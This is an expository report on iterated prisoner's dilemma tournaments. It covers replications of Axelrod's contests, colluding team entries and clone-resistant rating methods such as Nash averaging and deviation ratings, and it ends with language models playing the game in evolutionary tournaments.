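Chance probably doesn't explain why Champion's program fell. It scored about 12 points a game less in the replays than in 1980, while the scores of tit for tat and Borufsen's program changed by less than half a point. Champion's program outscored the two programs now in 2nd and 3rd place in only one of the 25,000 replays. The code that ran in 1980, whether or not it had the counting error, probably behaved differently from the corrected version.

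The replays also confirm Axelrod's regression. Knight and colleagues found that the same five opponents explain 95.7% of the variance. They compare this with 0.979, but in Axelrod's book that figure is the correlation. Squaring it gives 95.8% of the variance, which almost exactly matches their result.

### The same programs with new seeds

The replays used the same programs and game lengths and differed only in their random draws. The table shows the four programs that won most often and, for comparison, the programs by Champion and Rob Cave.

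| Program | Rank in 1980 | Rank in the replays | Average points per move | Share of replays won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit for tat | 1 | 1 | 2.878 | 63.2% |
| Borufsen | 3 | 2 | 2.861 | 31.4% |
| Harrington | 8 | 5 | 2.826 | 2.3% |
| Graaskamp and Katzen | 6 | 9 | 2.810 | 1.0% |
| Cave | 4 | 4 | 2.826 | 0% |
| Champion | 2 | 12 | 2.791 | 0% |

Tit for tat is clearly the best of the 63 programs on average, but it lost 36.8% of the replays. Borufsen's program, k42r in the surviving code, won most of those. It normally plays much like tit for tat but has ways of escaping from mutual or alternating defection. Every 25 moves it checks how often the opponent has cooperated and switches to defecting if the opponent looks random or very uncooperative.

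An entrant can have the best average and still lose often, because chance changes its lead from run to run. Tit for tat's average lead over Borufsen's program is only 0.017 points per move. If the lead follows a normal distribution, a standard deviation of about 0.04 would make it negative in a third of the replays. Averaging over 25 replays would reduce that standard deviation to 0.008, and tit for tat would then lead about 98% of the time. Over 25,000 replays, its first place is not in doubt. The 1980 tournament was run only once, and Borufsen's program could easily have won with other random draws.

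A program's chance of winning depends on how much its score varies as well as on its average. Cave's and Harrington's programs have the same average score, but Harrington's won 2.3% of the replays and Cave's won none. Harrington's program has more variable scores, so it occasionally scores far enough above its average to win.

### The same programs with new opponents

Knight and colleagues then tested how much the result depends on who entered. They added 209 strategies from the Axelrod-Python library to the original 63 and ran a tournament of all 272, repeating each game length 250 times. From those scores, they could calculate what would happen if any one to four of the newcomers joined the original field, using the same reasoning that allows one to remove a program from the first tournament. This gave them results for 78,760,605 different fields.

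| Newcomers | Number of fields | Tit for tat wins | Borufsen's program wins | A newcomer wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 209 | 84.7% | 14.8% | 0% |
| 2 | 21,736 | 71.7% | 26.9% | 0.1% |
| 3 | 1,499,784 | 60.8% | 36.6% | 0.3% |
| 4 | 77,238,876 | 75.4% | 21.7% | 1.8% |

Knight and colleagues say that adding one newcomer substantially increases tit for tat's chance of winning, to about 85%. This seems to be a mistake, because that figure isn't comparable with the 63% from the replays. The 63% is the share of single runs that tit for tat won, and chance strongly affects a single run. The 85% is the share of fields it won, 177 out of 209, with each field's winner based on 250 repetitions, which average out most of the chance. By that measure, tit for tat would almost certainly win the original field, so a newcomer can only reduce its share.

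In the other 32 fields, the newcomer doesn't win, but its games put Borufsen's program in first place (31 times) or Graaskamp and Katzen's (once). Only an unusual opponent can do this, because tit for tat's lead of 0.017 points per move is an average over 63 opponents. To overcome that lead through one newcomer, Borufsen's program has to score roughly one point per move more against it than tit for tat does.

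The last row of the table, for four newcomers, looks odd. A random pair of newcomers includes at least one of those 31 kingmakers 28% of the time, and a random set of three does so 38% of the time. Both figures are close to the share of fields that Borufsen's program wins. For sets of four the figure rises to 48%, but Borufsen's share drops to 22%. Sampling error can't explain the drop because the calculation covers every possible set, and Knight and colleagues don't explain it. The results for four newcomers should be checked before anyone relies on them.

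Even four newcomers make up only 6% of a field of 67, so these changes are mild. When Knight and colleagues added all the strategies from Stewart and Plotkin's 2012 tournament instead, ZDGTFT-2 won, Borufsen's program came second and tit for tat fourth.

### Strategies trained by computer

The original programs make up less than a quarter of the 272 entrants in the full tournament. The best of them is again Borufsen's, in 16th place. A computer developed 11 of the top 16 strategies by trial and error, including the winner, EvolvedLookerUp2_2_2.

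In *Reinforcement Learning Produces Dominant Strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Harper, Knight and colleagues (2017) explain how they made these strategies. EvolvedLookerUp2_2_2 is a table that lists a move for every combination of the opponent's first two moves and both players' last two moves. Six moves with two options each give 64 combinations. An evolutionary algorithm repeatedly altered such tables and kept the versions that scored best against a large collection of opponents. Other trained strategies use small neural networks or finite state machines, which switch between a fixed number of internal states according to the opponent's last move.

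Harper and colleagues entered the trained strategies in a tournament of 176 strategies with games of 200 moves, and repeated it 50,000 times. They took the top 11 places by median score. Tit for tat didn't win once. The best trained strategies never defect first, and they cooperate with other strong strategies, but they also learn to exploit weak ones, which tit for tat can't do.

However, the trained strategies were trained against many of the opponents they met in the tournament. Their results therefore show how well they fit that collection, and are weaker evidence of how they would do against unfamiliar programs. The tournament of 272 is a slightly better test because it adds Axelrod's original entrants, and the same two trained strategies again ranked highest. But the library already contained Python versions of some of those entrants, and most of the field still came from the library.

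### Accidental moves

Knight and colleagues also replayed the original field with a 1% chance that any move would flip between cooperation and defection. Such flips, usually called noise, are a known problem for tit for tat. After a single flip, two tit for tat players take turns defecting, and each averages 2.5 points per move instead of 3 until another flip changes the pattern.

With noise, the cooperation rate fell from 75% to 65%, and several programs from the middle of the ranking moved to the top. Borufsen's program came 10th, and tit for tat finished below it. The winner cooperated on 61% of moves and tit for tat on 70%. Knight and colleagues admit that adding noise isn't entirely fair to the entrants, who might have written more forgiving programs had they known that moves could go wrong.

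Axelrod had run a similar test, replaying the first tournament's 15 programs with a 1% chance that a program would misread its opponent's last move. Tit for tat won, and he took this as a sign that it could cope with moderate error. The two tests introduce errors differently, but their contrasting results suggest that tit for tat's tolerance of noise also depends on its opponents.

Some of the original entrants rank higher when noise is added to a larger field. In the tournament of 272, the best of them rises from 16th place without noise to 5th with 1% noise and 3rd with 5%. Knight and colleagues suggest features that were unnecessary complications in the 1980 field become useful when opponents are more varied and make mistakes.

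### A field that suited tit for tat

The 63 programs cooperated on 75% of their moves in the replays, and only those in the bottom 14% of the ranking cooperated less than half the time. This much cooperation is unsurprising because the entrants all knew that tit for tat had won the first tournament, and many submitted variations on it or programs designed to cooperate with it.

Such opponents suit tit for tat. Two programs that both retaliate and forgive will settle into cooperation, and tit for tat's average score of 434.73 was 96% of what unbroken cooperation would have earned. Its main weakness is that it never exploits weak opponents, but there was little to gain from them in this field, and programs that tried usually provoked retaliation. Even Tester backs down after tit for tat first retaliates. Axelrod himself writes that part of tit for tat's success may be that other programs "anticipate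 its presence and are designed to do well with it".

In their paper on the replication, Knight and colleagues call tit for tat remarkably robust as long as most opponents come from the original pool. But in a blog post about the same work, Knight argues that its repeated wins show how well the environment suited it, not how strong it was, and that "[g]eneralising from that tournament is a mistake."

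Tit for tat remains the best program on average with new seeds, and it usually wins when a few newcomers join. It loses its lead with 1% noise or a much more varied field. It is still a strong strategy, placing fourth among the combined entrants of two tournaments, but these results contradict the claim that it is the best strategy for the iterated prisoner's dilemma in general.

### Thousands of random pools

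The tournament of 272 used only one pool of strategies. *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies* (Glynatsi, Knight and Harper, 2024) studied thousands of pools drawn at random from 195 strategies in the Axelrod-Python library. For each trial, a program picked a pool size between 3 and 195, drew that many strategies, and entered them in four tournaments: a standard one, one with noise, one in which each move could be the last, and one with both noise and random endings. It also randomly chose the number of moves (up to 200), the number of repetitions (10 to 100), the noise level and the chance of ending at random. An earlier version, *A meta analysis of tournaments and an evaluation of performance* (Glynatsi and Knight, 2020), reports 45,686 tournaments, which the published text rounds to 45,600.

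Ranks were scaled from 0 for the winner to 1 for last place so that pools of different sizes could be compared. Tit for tat's median rank in standard tournaments was 0.34, so it typically finished about a third of the way down. The best strategy, Evolved HMM 5, had a median of 0.007 and was one of ten trained strategies from Harper and colleagues in the top 15. Random pools are a much better test than a single field, but these pools all came from the same library of strategies, and the trained strategies had been matched against much of that library during training.

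An organiser's choice of noise levels can greatly affect such a ranking. In an earlier version of their study, Glynatsi and Knight let the chance of a flipped move go as high as 100%. Above 50%, most of a strategy's moves are flipped, and a strategy that simply repeats five cooperations and a defection made the top 15. The published version considers only noise of up to 10%, which leaves about 1,150 noisy tournaments. Its top 15 has no strategy in common with the earlier one, and DBS, which was designed for noise, now comes first.

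Both versions conclude that no strategy does well in every setting. With the narrower range, though, Evolved FSM 16 Noise 05 comes fairly close. This finite state machine, trained with 5% noise, ranks among the top four in all four types of tournament.

Glynatsi and colleagues also looked for traits that successful strategies share. In standard tournaments, strategies that kept cooperating after mutual cooperation tended to rank higher (a correlation of 0.50 with a better rank). Those that cooperated after mutual defection tended to rank lower (a correlation of 0.41 with a worse rank). More cooperative strategies did better overall in standard tournaments but worse in noisy ones. In most settings, the winners' cooperation rates were close to their tournament's average.

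They use these results to revise Axelrod's advice. They still recommend being nice when there is no noise or games are long, and responding to both cooperation and defection. Axelrod warned against envy and excessive cleverness, but they recommend being "a little bit envious", meaning willing to take some advantage of opponents, and see nothing wrong with cleverness. They add a recommendation to adapt to how cooperative the other players are.

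These are correlations, and some of the traits are partly results of the games themselves. A strategy's cooperation rate depends on its opponents, and any strategy that reciprocates will tend to match the average of its pool. Tit for tat matches its opponents almost exactly because it copies their moves, yet it typically finishes a third of the way down the rankings. Matching the average is not enough to win, and it may be a side effect of reciprocity rather than a separate cause of success.

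## Teams of entries, clones and ratings that resist them

Contestants in Axelrod's tournaments had no control over which opponents their program faced. In 2004 the computer scientists Graham Kendall, Paul Darwen and Xin Yao marked the 20th anniversary of those tournaments with a new contest that let each researcher enter several programs. A team from the University of Southampton used this rule to enter programs that would play one another. These programs recognised their teammates by their opening moves and then helped a chosen one to win. The team took the top three of 223 places.

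In the Wired report *New Tack Wins Prisoner's Dilemma*, Grossman (2004) says Southampton entered 60 programs. But in the team's own paper, *Coordinating team players within a noisy Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma tournament*, Rogers, Dash and colleagues (2007) describe four teams of 28 programs, 112 in total, or just over half of the field.

### How a team wins

Each team had a leader and ordinary members. Every program opened with a fixed sequence of moves, one for leaders and another for ordinary members, and compared the opponent's opening with both. If an ordinary member recognised its leader, it cooperated for the rest of the game while the leader defected, so the leader earned 5 points a move and the member nothing. Two ordinary members cooperated with each other. Against anyone else, an ordinary member always defected, which held the opponent to at most 1 point a move. Against outsiders,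 the leader cooperated for two moves to repair any damage done by its opening, then played tit for tat.

The ordinary members of a team are designed to help its leader win. Each of them gives the leader 4 points a move more than it gives an outsider, in one of the leader's 223 pairings. If 27 of a team's 28 programs do this, they add up to 27 × 4/223 = 0.48 points a move to the leader's advantage over an outsider. By comparison, tit for tat led the field by 0.017 points a move in the replays of Axelrod's second tournament.

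The 2004 scores fit this estimate fairly well. *On some winning strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, by Slany and Kienreich, who competed against Southampton, gives the results of the league without noise. The winner scored 117,057 points and the best outsider 100,611, a lead of 16%, or about 0.37 points a move if games averaged 200 moves. The outsider was GRIM, which, like Friedman's program in 1980, never cooperates again after a single defection. Slany and Kienreich think it did well because so many of its opponents defected against every outsider. Rogers and colleagues report a winning margin of 13%, apparently for the contest's other league, which had noise.

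A small team needs a leader to win. Suppose the members of a team making up a share x of the field cooperate with one another and defect against everyone else, while the outsiders cooperate among themselves. A member then averages 3x + (1 − x) points a move and an outsider 3(1 − x) + x, so the team scores higher only if it is more than half of the field. Rogers and colleagues found that a team with a leader typically needs less than 15% of the field. The researchers told Grossman that about 20 programs would have been enough to win the contest.

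Slany and Kienreich had a team and tried to enter another with more than 10,000 numbered clones, of which the organisers admitted one. Slany and Kienreich calculated the effect of 100 more clones in games of 200 moves. Each clone would have given its leader 200 × 5 = 1,000 points and every other program 200. Their leader, which actually came sixth with 96,291 points, would have won with 196,291 without any change to its code, 43% more than the 137,057 that Southampton's winner would have scored.

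### Recognising a teammate through noise

A secret opening is less useful when moves can go wrong. Rogers and colleagues work with a chance γ of 1 in 10 that a program makes the opposite of its intended move. If the opening has L moves, two teammates recognise each other only if both complete it without an error:

P(recognise a teammate) = (1 − γ)^(2L)

A longer opening is harder to complete but also harder to match by accident. There are 2^L possible openings, and the team uses two of them, so

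P(not mistaking an outsider for a teammate) = 1 − 2/2^L

With seven moves, the team would correctly reject 98% of outsiders but recognise only 23% of teammates. With three moves, it would reject 75% of outsiders and recognise 53% of teammates. In simulated tournaments, about seven moves worked best without noise and three worked best with noise.

The team improved on this with error-correcting codes, which add redundant symbols to a message so that the receiver can work out the original even if a few symbols arrive wrong. In 2004 the team used a Hamming code, which turns a four-bit message into seven moves and can correct one error. The chance of at most one error in seven moves is 0.9⁷ + 7 × 0.1 × 0.9⁶ = 0.85, and both openings must be decoded correctly, so teammates recognise each other 0.85² = 72% of the time. In 2005 the team switched to a BCH code, which spreads five bits over 15 moves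 and can correct three errors. This raises recognition to 89%, and the program correctly rejects 94% of outsiders.

Rogers and colleagues tested the BCH code against 18 standard strategies with 10% noise and averaged the results of 1,000 tournaments. Without a team, tit for tat came sixth with 2.245 points a move. When a team of a leader and four ordinary members entered, the leader averaged 2.568, the ordinary members took second to fifth place, and the best outsider averaged 2.218. The independent tit for tat player fell to 2.103, although the leader also played tit for tat against outsiders.

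Noise made teams more effective. A team of three won 36% of tournaments without noise and 86% with 10% noise. Strategies that rely on reciprocity have trouble sustaining cooperation after errors, while teammates that have recognised each other ignore them.

### The 2005 contest and the problem of detection

The organisers capped entries at 20 per institution for the 2005 contest, and many more researchers entered teams. The Godfather, the leader of Slany and Kienreich's team, won the 192-entrant league without noise. Programs from different teams took three of the top four places. Southampton won the league with noise, this time by 5% over five runs, and the other teams did worse there than in the league without noise.

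A separate league of 50 strategies allowed only one entry per team. Slany and Kienreich's entry, a forgiving variant of tit for tat, finished 1.2% behind a program called APavlov. They noticed that two programs near the bottom kept cooperating while APavlov defected against them, and suspected a hidden team. But the same two programs also kept cooperating when Slany and Kienreich's own entry defected, and there was no arrangement between them. They concluded that the pattern was most likely an accident, because both leading programs made moves meant to restore broken cooperation, and those moves happened to trigger the other two programs' submissive behaviour.

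They had themselves tested the organisers' vigilance in 2004 by submitting a helper program from a Romanian email account under an invented student's name, with deliberate typing errors, and nobody noticed.

Slany and Kienreich also prove that no general procedure can decide whether two programs collude. They define collusion as a stretch of moves, after an opening of some length, in which one program always defects and the other always cooperates. For any computer program M, one can write an entrant that first runs M and, if M finishes, defects against a partner that always cooperates. Anyone who could decide whether these two collude could also decide whether M finishes, which Alan Turing proved impossible in general. But the proof depends on programs that may run forever, and a tournament organiser can set a time limit and look at the moves. The APavlov case better illustrates the practical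 difficulty, because it was unclear from the moves whether anyone had planned them.

Other formats don't reliably solve the problem either. Rogers and colleagues tested three formats that other researchers had proposed to weaken teams, again with 10% noise. The table shows how often a team member won.

| Format | Team of two | Team of three | Team of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary round robin | 48% | 86% | 96% |
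| Repeated, with high scorers multiplying | 61% | 77% | 94% |
| Repeated, removing the lowest total so far | 77% | 100% | 100% |
| Repeated, removing the lowest score in the latest round | 46% | 49% | 55% |

The formats rely on members who sacrifice themselves finishing near the bottom and dropping out. This happens without noise, and the formats are then moderately effective. With noise, the members gain more from cooperating with one another than they lose to their leader, so they survive. The last format helps most, but largely because a single round robin is noisy and often removes the wrong program.

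### Did Southampton beat tit for tat?

The university's announcement, Lewis (2004), *Prisoner's Dilemma Competition won by ECS team*, quotes Nick Jennings, who led the team, as saying, "Our solution beats the standard tit-for-tat strategy." Kendall told Grossman that the rules allowed the team's approach, but that multiple entries made it hard to say whether the strategy would beat tit for tat in the original version of the contest.

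*Tit for Tat*, a blog post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, argues that the Southampton team merely exploited a rule under which only first place counts. The average Southampton program apparently scored less than tit for tat, so a team that wanted the highest total should have entered only tit for tat. This is a good objection for games without noise, where two tit for tat players earn the full 3 points a move. With frequent errors, two such players soon spend equal time in each of the four possible outcomes and average (3 + 0 + 5 + 1)/4 = 2.25. Tit for tat scored 2.245 against the 18 standard strategies in the simulated field with noise, so a team of five tit for tat players would average about 2.25 there. Southampton's team of five averaged 2.349, so in that field its method was better even for the team as a whole.

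*Strong Reciprocity Rules OK* (2004), a post on the weblog Three-Toed Sloth, also objects that the members who sacrifice themselves have no reason to do so. It argues that a mutant that recognised the leader but defected against it would do better than an obedient member, and that without obedient members the leaders would fail too. Jennings, however, told Grossman that initial results showed the strategy to be evolutionarily stable, meaning that a population of colluders would resist newcomers. The tournaments in which high scorers multiplied don't settle this, because they only copied existing programs and never introduced such a mutant.

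Southampton won fairly, since the organisers had invited teams. But its leader played tit for tat against every entry from outside the team, so the win can't be evidence of a better way to play against them.

### Clones and cycles

Duplicate entries can change a ranking even if they exchange no secret signals and nobody intends the effect. A company might enter five versions of one model, or several contestants might build their agents on the same model.

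Suppose three entrants form a cycle in which A always beats B, B always beats C, and C always beats A. Each wins one of its two games, so all three score 1/2. Adding a clone of C that draws with the original changes the scores of A and B. A beats B but loses to both copies of C, so it scores 1/3. B loses to A but beats both copies, so it scores 2/3. C beats A, loses to B and draws with its clone, so it still scores (1 + 0 + 1/2)/3 = 1/2.

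| Entrant | One copy of C | Two copies of C | k copies of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/(k + 1) |
| B | 1/2 | 2/3 | k/(k + 1) |
| C | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The clones of C help B, which beats them, and hurt A, which loses to them, but they don't help C. Someone who wants B to win can enter more copies of C. With nine copies, B scores 90%.

A fitted rating has the same problem, because no single strength number per entrant can represent a cycle. A would need a higher number than B, B a higher one than C, and C a higher one than A. Balduzzi and colleagues give the exact condition. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the logarithm of i's odds of beating j is a difference of two ratings, r_i − r_j. Going around any three entrants, the differences cancel:

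(r_A − r_B) + (r_B − r_C) + (r_C − r_A) = 0

Ratings can reproduce the results only if the observed log-odds also add up to zero around every such loop. If each favourite in the cycle wins 75% of its games, the odds are 3 to 1 and the sum is 3 log 3, or about 3.3. The best fit gives all three the same rating and so predicts 50% for every pairing. Adding a clone of C makes the prediction for B against A worse. The fit then puts B 44 Elo points above C and C 44 points above A, so it predicts that B will win 62% of its games against A, but B actually wins 25%.

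Real programs can also beat each other in a cycle. Balduzzi and colleagues fitted Elo ratings to eight Go programs, including Zen and two versions of DeepMind's AlphaGo. One AlphaGo version beat the other in 70% of games but lost to Zen in 60%, while the other version beat Zen every time. The ratings predicted the wrong favourite in two of these three pairings.

Balduzzi and colleagues give each entrant two more numbers, c_i and d_i, which can correct such predictions. They add the term c_i d_j − d_i c_j to the difference in ratings, so an entrant can be strong against one opponent and weak against another. With this term, the model picked the right favourite in all three pairings. The model still doesn't determine who should come first when there is a cycle.

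### Nash averaging

Balduzzi and colleagues proposed Nash averaging in 2018 so that duplicate entries would not affect a ranking. The weights w_j normally follow from the entry list, but Nash averaging calculates them from the payoff table.

Imagine two managers who each choose an entrant to represent them. They choose at the same time and may randomise, so each really picks a mix of entrants. The payoff is the log-odds that one manager's entrant beats the other's. A pair of mixes is a Nash equilibrium if neither manager can do better by changing only their own. Because one manager's gain is the other's loss, an equilibrium mix p has a simple property: no entrant does better than break even against it on average. There may be several such mixes, and the method takes the one that spreads its weight most evenly, technically the one with maximum entropy. An entrant's Nash average is its average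 payoff against that mix:

n_i = Σ_j A_ij p_j

A certain win has infinite log-odds, so the example here counts a win as +1, a loss as −1 and a draw as 0. Let a, b and c be the weights of A, B and all copies of C together. The mix is unbeatable if

- A gains nothing against it: b − c ≤ 0
- B gains nothing against it: c − a ≤ 0
- C gains nothing against it: a − b ≤ 0

Together these inequalities give b ≤ c ≤ a ≤ b, so all three weights equal 1/3. With one copy of C, each entrant's Nash average is 1/3 − 1/3 = 0. With two copies, the most even mix gives each copy 1/6. A then averages 1/3 − 1/6 − 1/6 = 0, B averages −1/3 + 1/6 + 1/6 = 0, and each copy of C averages 1/3 − 1/3 = 0. Adding the clone therefore leaves all the entrants tied.

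If there is no cycle and one entrant is the strongest, the equilibrium puts all its weight on that entrant. Every other entrant's rating then depends only on how it does against the strongest one.

The method also works for a set of tasks if one manager chooses agents and the other chooses tasks on which those agents do badly. Balduzzi and colleagues applied this to published scores of 20 agents on 54 Atari video games. The human player tied for first, although many researchers thought programs had already surpassed people on this benchmark. Balduzzi and colleagues explain the discrepancy by arguing that the benchmark contains too many games that suit the programs. The paper has no experiments with language models.

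### Ratings when prompts are players too

In Chatbot Arena, the best-known language model arena, users submit prompts and choose between two models' answers, so prompts can be duplicated too. Someone who submits the same kind of prompt many times gives it more weight, and models that handle it well move up the ranking. In *Re-evaluating Open-Ended Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Liu, Gemp and colleagues (2025) simulated developers who repeatedly released whichever new model would get the highest Elo rating. The models increasingly specialised in the skill most common among the first prompts.

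Liu and colleagues treat the evaluation as a game with three players. One picks a prompt, and the other two, the "king" and the "rebel", each pick a model to answer it. The king scores between −1 and +1 depending on whose answer is better, and the rebel gets the opposite score. The prompt player scores more the further apart the two answers are, so it favours prompts that separate the models. The rebel also loses a point for picking the king's model, which stops both from always choosing the same one. A model's rating is how much the king's score would change at equilibrium if the king switched to that model.

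With three players there can be many equilibria, and they can give different ratings. To choose one, Liu and colleagues start with each player spreading its choices evenly, then gradually make the players more sensitive to their payoffs and follow the equilibrium as it changes. The usual even starting point would bring back the clone problem, because with one copy of A and nine of B, it gives B 90% of the weight. They therefore use a new measure of evenness, affinity entropy, which compares options' payoffs in pairs and counts identical options as one.

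The test used 17 language models and 500 prompts, with Gemini 1.5 Pro as the judge. The equilibrium and Elo rankings were close at first, and both put Gemini 1.5 Pro on top. The test then added copies of prompts on which that model did badly. By 250 copies it had dropped well down the Elo ranking, but it stayed first in the equilibrium ranking even with 500 copies.

The method withstood exact copies of prompts in the test, which included no copies of models. The guarantee doesn't cover near-copies, although Liu and colleagues report that the ranking then changes only gradually. The order of the models is weaker evidence because the judge was itself the top-ranked model, and Liu and colleagues warn that it may prefer its own answers.

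### Deviation ratings

Marris, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Deviation Ratings*, avoid having to choose one equilibrium. They use a looser concept, the coarse correlated equilibrium. A mediator draws a combination of choices for all players at random from a known distribution σ. The distribution is an equilibrium if no player would gain by ignoring the mediator and committing in advance to one fixed option. The average gain from committing to option x is

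δ(x) = Σ_a σ(a) [G(x, others' choices in a) − G(a)]

where a is a combination that the mediator may draw and G is the player's payoff. At equilibrium, none of these gains is above zero.

The algorithm looks for the distribution that makes the largest gain as small as possible, which is the equilibrium that players would be most reluctant to leave. Options whose gain equals this maximum get it as their rating. The algorithm then fixes those ratings and repeats the procedure for the remaining options until all are rated. The ratings are unique, even though several distributions may lead to them. Each step is a linear program, a type of optimisation problem that computers solve efficiently.

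A clone can't change the result, because it has the same payoffs as the original and so only repeats a condition already in the problem. Voting theorists call this property independence of clones. The term goes back to a 1987 paper by Nicolaus Tideman, whose program came second in Axelrod's first tournament.

For two players with opposed interests, deviation ratings equal Nash averages up to a constant, so all entrants in the A, B and C example tie under both methods. With more players, deviation ratings cover games that Nash averaging can't.

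Marris and colleagues applied deviation ratings to LiveBench, a language model benchmark with 18 tasks. They turned the scores into a three-player game in which two players choose models and the third chooses a task that separates them. Simple averages and Elo produced nearly identical ratings. Under the deviation ratings, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.1 405B and Gemini 1.5 Pro shared first place. Each was particularly good at a different task, for example Claude at writing code and Gemini at summarising. The tie is reasonable if nobody can say which tasks matter more, but it won't help someone who has to choose one model.

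### What these ratings cost

The choice of equilibrium can decide the winner, as the 10-round prisoner's dilemma from the start of this report shows. If everyone else plays tit for tat, tit for tat earns 30 points and always defect earns 14. If everyone else always defects, always defect earns 10 and tit for tat earns 9. Everyone playing tit for tat is therefore an equilibrium, and so is everyone defecting. A rating based on the first equilibrium puts tit for tat ahead of always defect, and one based on the second reverses that order. Both ratings are immune to clones, so clone immunity doesn't help an organiser choose between them.

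Small errors in the payoff table can also change the equilibrium sharply. In an example from Balduzzi and colleagues, A beats B in about 82% of games, B beats C equally often, and A and C are almost even. If A wins 49.5% of its games against C, the three form a cycle and all have a rating of zero. If A wins 50.5%, it beats both others, the equilibrium puts all its weight on A, and B's rating drops to −1.51, its log-odds against A. A simple average would hardly change between the two cases. An organiser would need about 38,000 games between A and C for a 95% interval narrow enough to distinguish 50.5% from an even match.

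*Active Evaluation of General Agents* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2026) measured how quickly different methods recover a ranking from limited data. In each round, an algorithm chose a task and two agents, received a noisy score for each agent, and updated its ranking. The tests used artificial data with a known true ranking, and results for eight agents on 57 Atari games simulated from published means and standard deviations. The table shows the average error over 10,000 rounds, where 0 is perfect. The error mostly reflects whether the method found the right top three of the eight agents.

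| Method | Artificial data, tasks mostly agree | Artificial data, tasks agree less | Atari |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple average | 0.003 | 0.049 | 0.242 |
| Elo, fitted to all results so far | 0.009 | 0.050 | 0.033 |
| Soft Condorcet Optimization | 0.012 | 0.063 | 0.019 |
| Nash averaging | 0.124 | 0.285 | 0.241 |

Soft Condorcet Optimization searches for the ranking that contradicts the fewest pairwise results. The Atari figure for Nash averaging comes from a version that updates after each result instead of recalculating from all the data. Lanctot and colleagues conclude that Elo is consistently reliable in practice, despite its known theoretical flaws.

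Nash averaging did badly partly because the experiment judged it by how close it came to a consensus of the tasks, which it isn't designed to find. Its equilibrium gives more weight to tasks on which the agents score worst, and those tasks may rank the agents in an unusual order. In the artificial data, the "true" ranking is the one around which the tasks' own rankings scatter. For Atari, it is the ranking that disagrees least with the 57 games on average. More data would make Nash averaging more precise but wouldn't necessarily bring it closer to the consensus. The experiment is good evidence against using Nash averaging to find the consensus of a set of tasks, but weaker evidence about tournaments in which agents play each other.

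A rating that is immune to clones also offers only limited protection against teams like Southampton's. It gives a hundred identical helpers no more weight than one, but the first helper is a new entrant and can still change the result. A team could also make each helper slightly different, and the guarantee covers only exact copies.

Finally, the equilibrium weights may not match how often an agent will actually meet each opponent. Suppose a company wants a bargaining agent that will mostly deal with cheap, older models. If one strong model beats all the others, Nash averaging gives the older models no weight and ranks the candidates by their results against the strong model, which the company's agent may never face. A plain average over the older models would suit the company better, even though someone could distort it by adding clones.

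## Language models in prisoner's dilemma tournaments

A language model can play the prisoner's dilemma if its prompt explains the payoffs, lists the moves so far and asks for the next one. In *Nicer Than Humans*, Fontana, Pierri and Aiello (2024) had three models play games of 100 rounds and repeated each game 100 times. They quizzed the models on the rules and the game's history, and revised the prompt until most answers were right. Every opponent cooperated at random with a fixed probability, so the results describe how the models play but don't show how they would place in a tournament.

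Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, ran seven tournaments in which high-scoring strategies gained copies between phases and low-scoring ones lost them. Six of the tournaments began with 24 agents: two copies each of ten classic strategies, a Google Gemini model and an OpenAI model. In each of five phases, every agent played every other once, which makes 24 × 23/2 = 276 matches.

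The matches used Axelrod's payoffs. Each match had a 10%, 25% or 75% chance of ending after every round, with a limit of 30 rounds, so matches averaged about 9.6, 4 or 1.3 rounds. In the prompt, the models were told the chance of ending and asked to maximise their total score and give their reasoning before each move. The "basic" models were GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Flash, and the "advanced" ones were GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. All four are small models, and much stronger ones have since replaced them.

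One tournament, labelled "mutation" in the table, added a new random player to the pool after each phase. The last tournament had only 20 agents, four copies each of Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku, the two advanced models, a random player and a Bayesian strategy. The Bayesian strategy estimates which of four simple strategies its opponent is using and plays the best reply to it.

| Models | Chance of ending | Gemini copies in phase 5 | OpenAI copies in phase 5 | Most numerous | Eliminated |
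|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 10% | 2 | 2 | Win-stay, lose-shift (6) | Alternator, Prober, random player, suspicious tit for tat |
| Basic | 25% | 2 | 2 | Tit for tat (3) | None |
| Advanced | 10% | 2 | 3 | Bayesian (7) | Alternator, random player |
| Advanced | 25% | 2 | 2 | All equal | None |
| Advanced | 75% | 16 | 0 | Gemini (16) | All but Gemini and suspicious tit for tat (8) |
| Advanced, with mutation | 10% | 3 | 2 | Bayesian and generous tit for tat (4 each) | Alternator, Prober, suspicious tit for tat |
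| Three companies | 10% | 6 | 3 | Bayesian and Gemini (6 each) | Random player |

The last tournament ended with five copies of Claude. Payne and Alloui-Cros conclude that the companies' models have lasting "strategic fingerprints". They describe Gemini as ruthless and adaptable, OpenAI's models as cooperative even when cooperation ruins them, and Claude as the most forgiving.

### How the models played

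A model's fingerprint is how often it cooperates after each possible outcome of the previous round. In the 10% tournament, the advanced OpenAI model cooperated 15.5% of the time after its opponent exploited it, and Gemini did so 3.4% of the time. In the tournament with three companies, the same rates were 62.6% for Claude, 47.3% for the OpenAI model and 9.1% for Gemini. Over all moves, OpenAI's model cooperated more often than Gemini in each of the seven tournaments.

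This is good evidence that these particular models played differently when given this prompt. But moves in the same match aren't independent, and in the advanced tournament with a 25% chance of ending after each round, the models' 1,729 decisions came from only 430 matches.

It's harder to compare one model's fingerprint between tournaments, because a fingerprint takes only the previous round into account, while the models saw up to 20 earlier moves. When a cooperative opponent defects, it's often after a long run of cooperation, whereas a random player has usually defected several times already. A model that always reacted to the same history in the same way would therefore look more forgiving in a friendlier pool. Payne and Alloui-Cros think Gemini was friendlier in the three-company tournament because it realised that its opponents weren't simple programs, but this effect could also explain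 the difference.

A few of the claims about play rest on very little data. Payne and Alloui-Cros had two language models classify a random tenth of the explanations that accompanied the moves. They report that OpenAI's model mentioned the length of the game in only 30% of its explanations (three out of ten) when matches had a 75% chance of ending, and they connect this with the model's elimination.

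### Which models prospered

Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each condition once. The models made 31,949 decisions, but each condition gives only one observation of which model prospers. Estimating how often Gemini ends up with more copies than OpenAI's model would require running the whole tournament many times.

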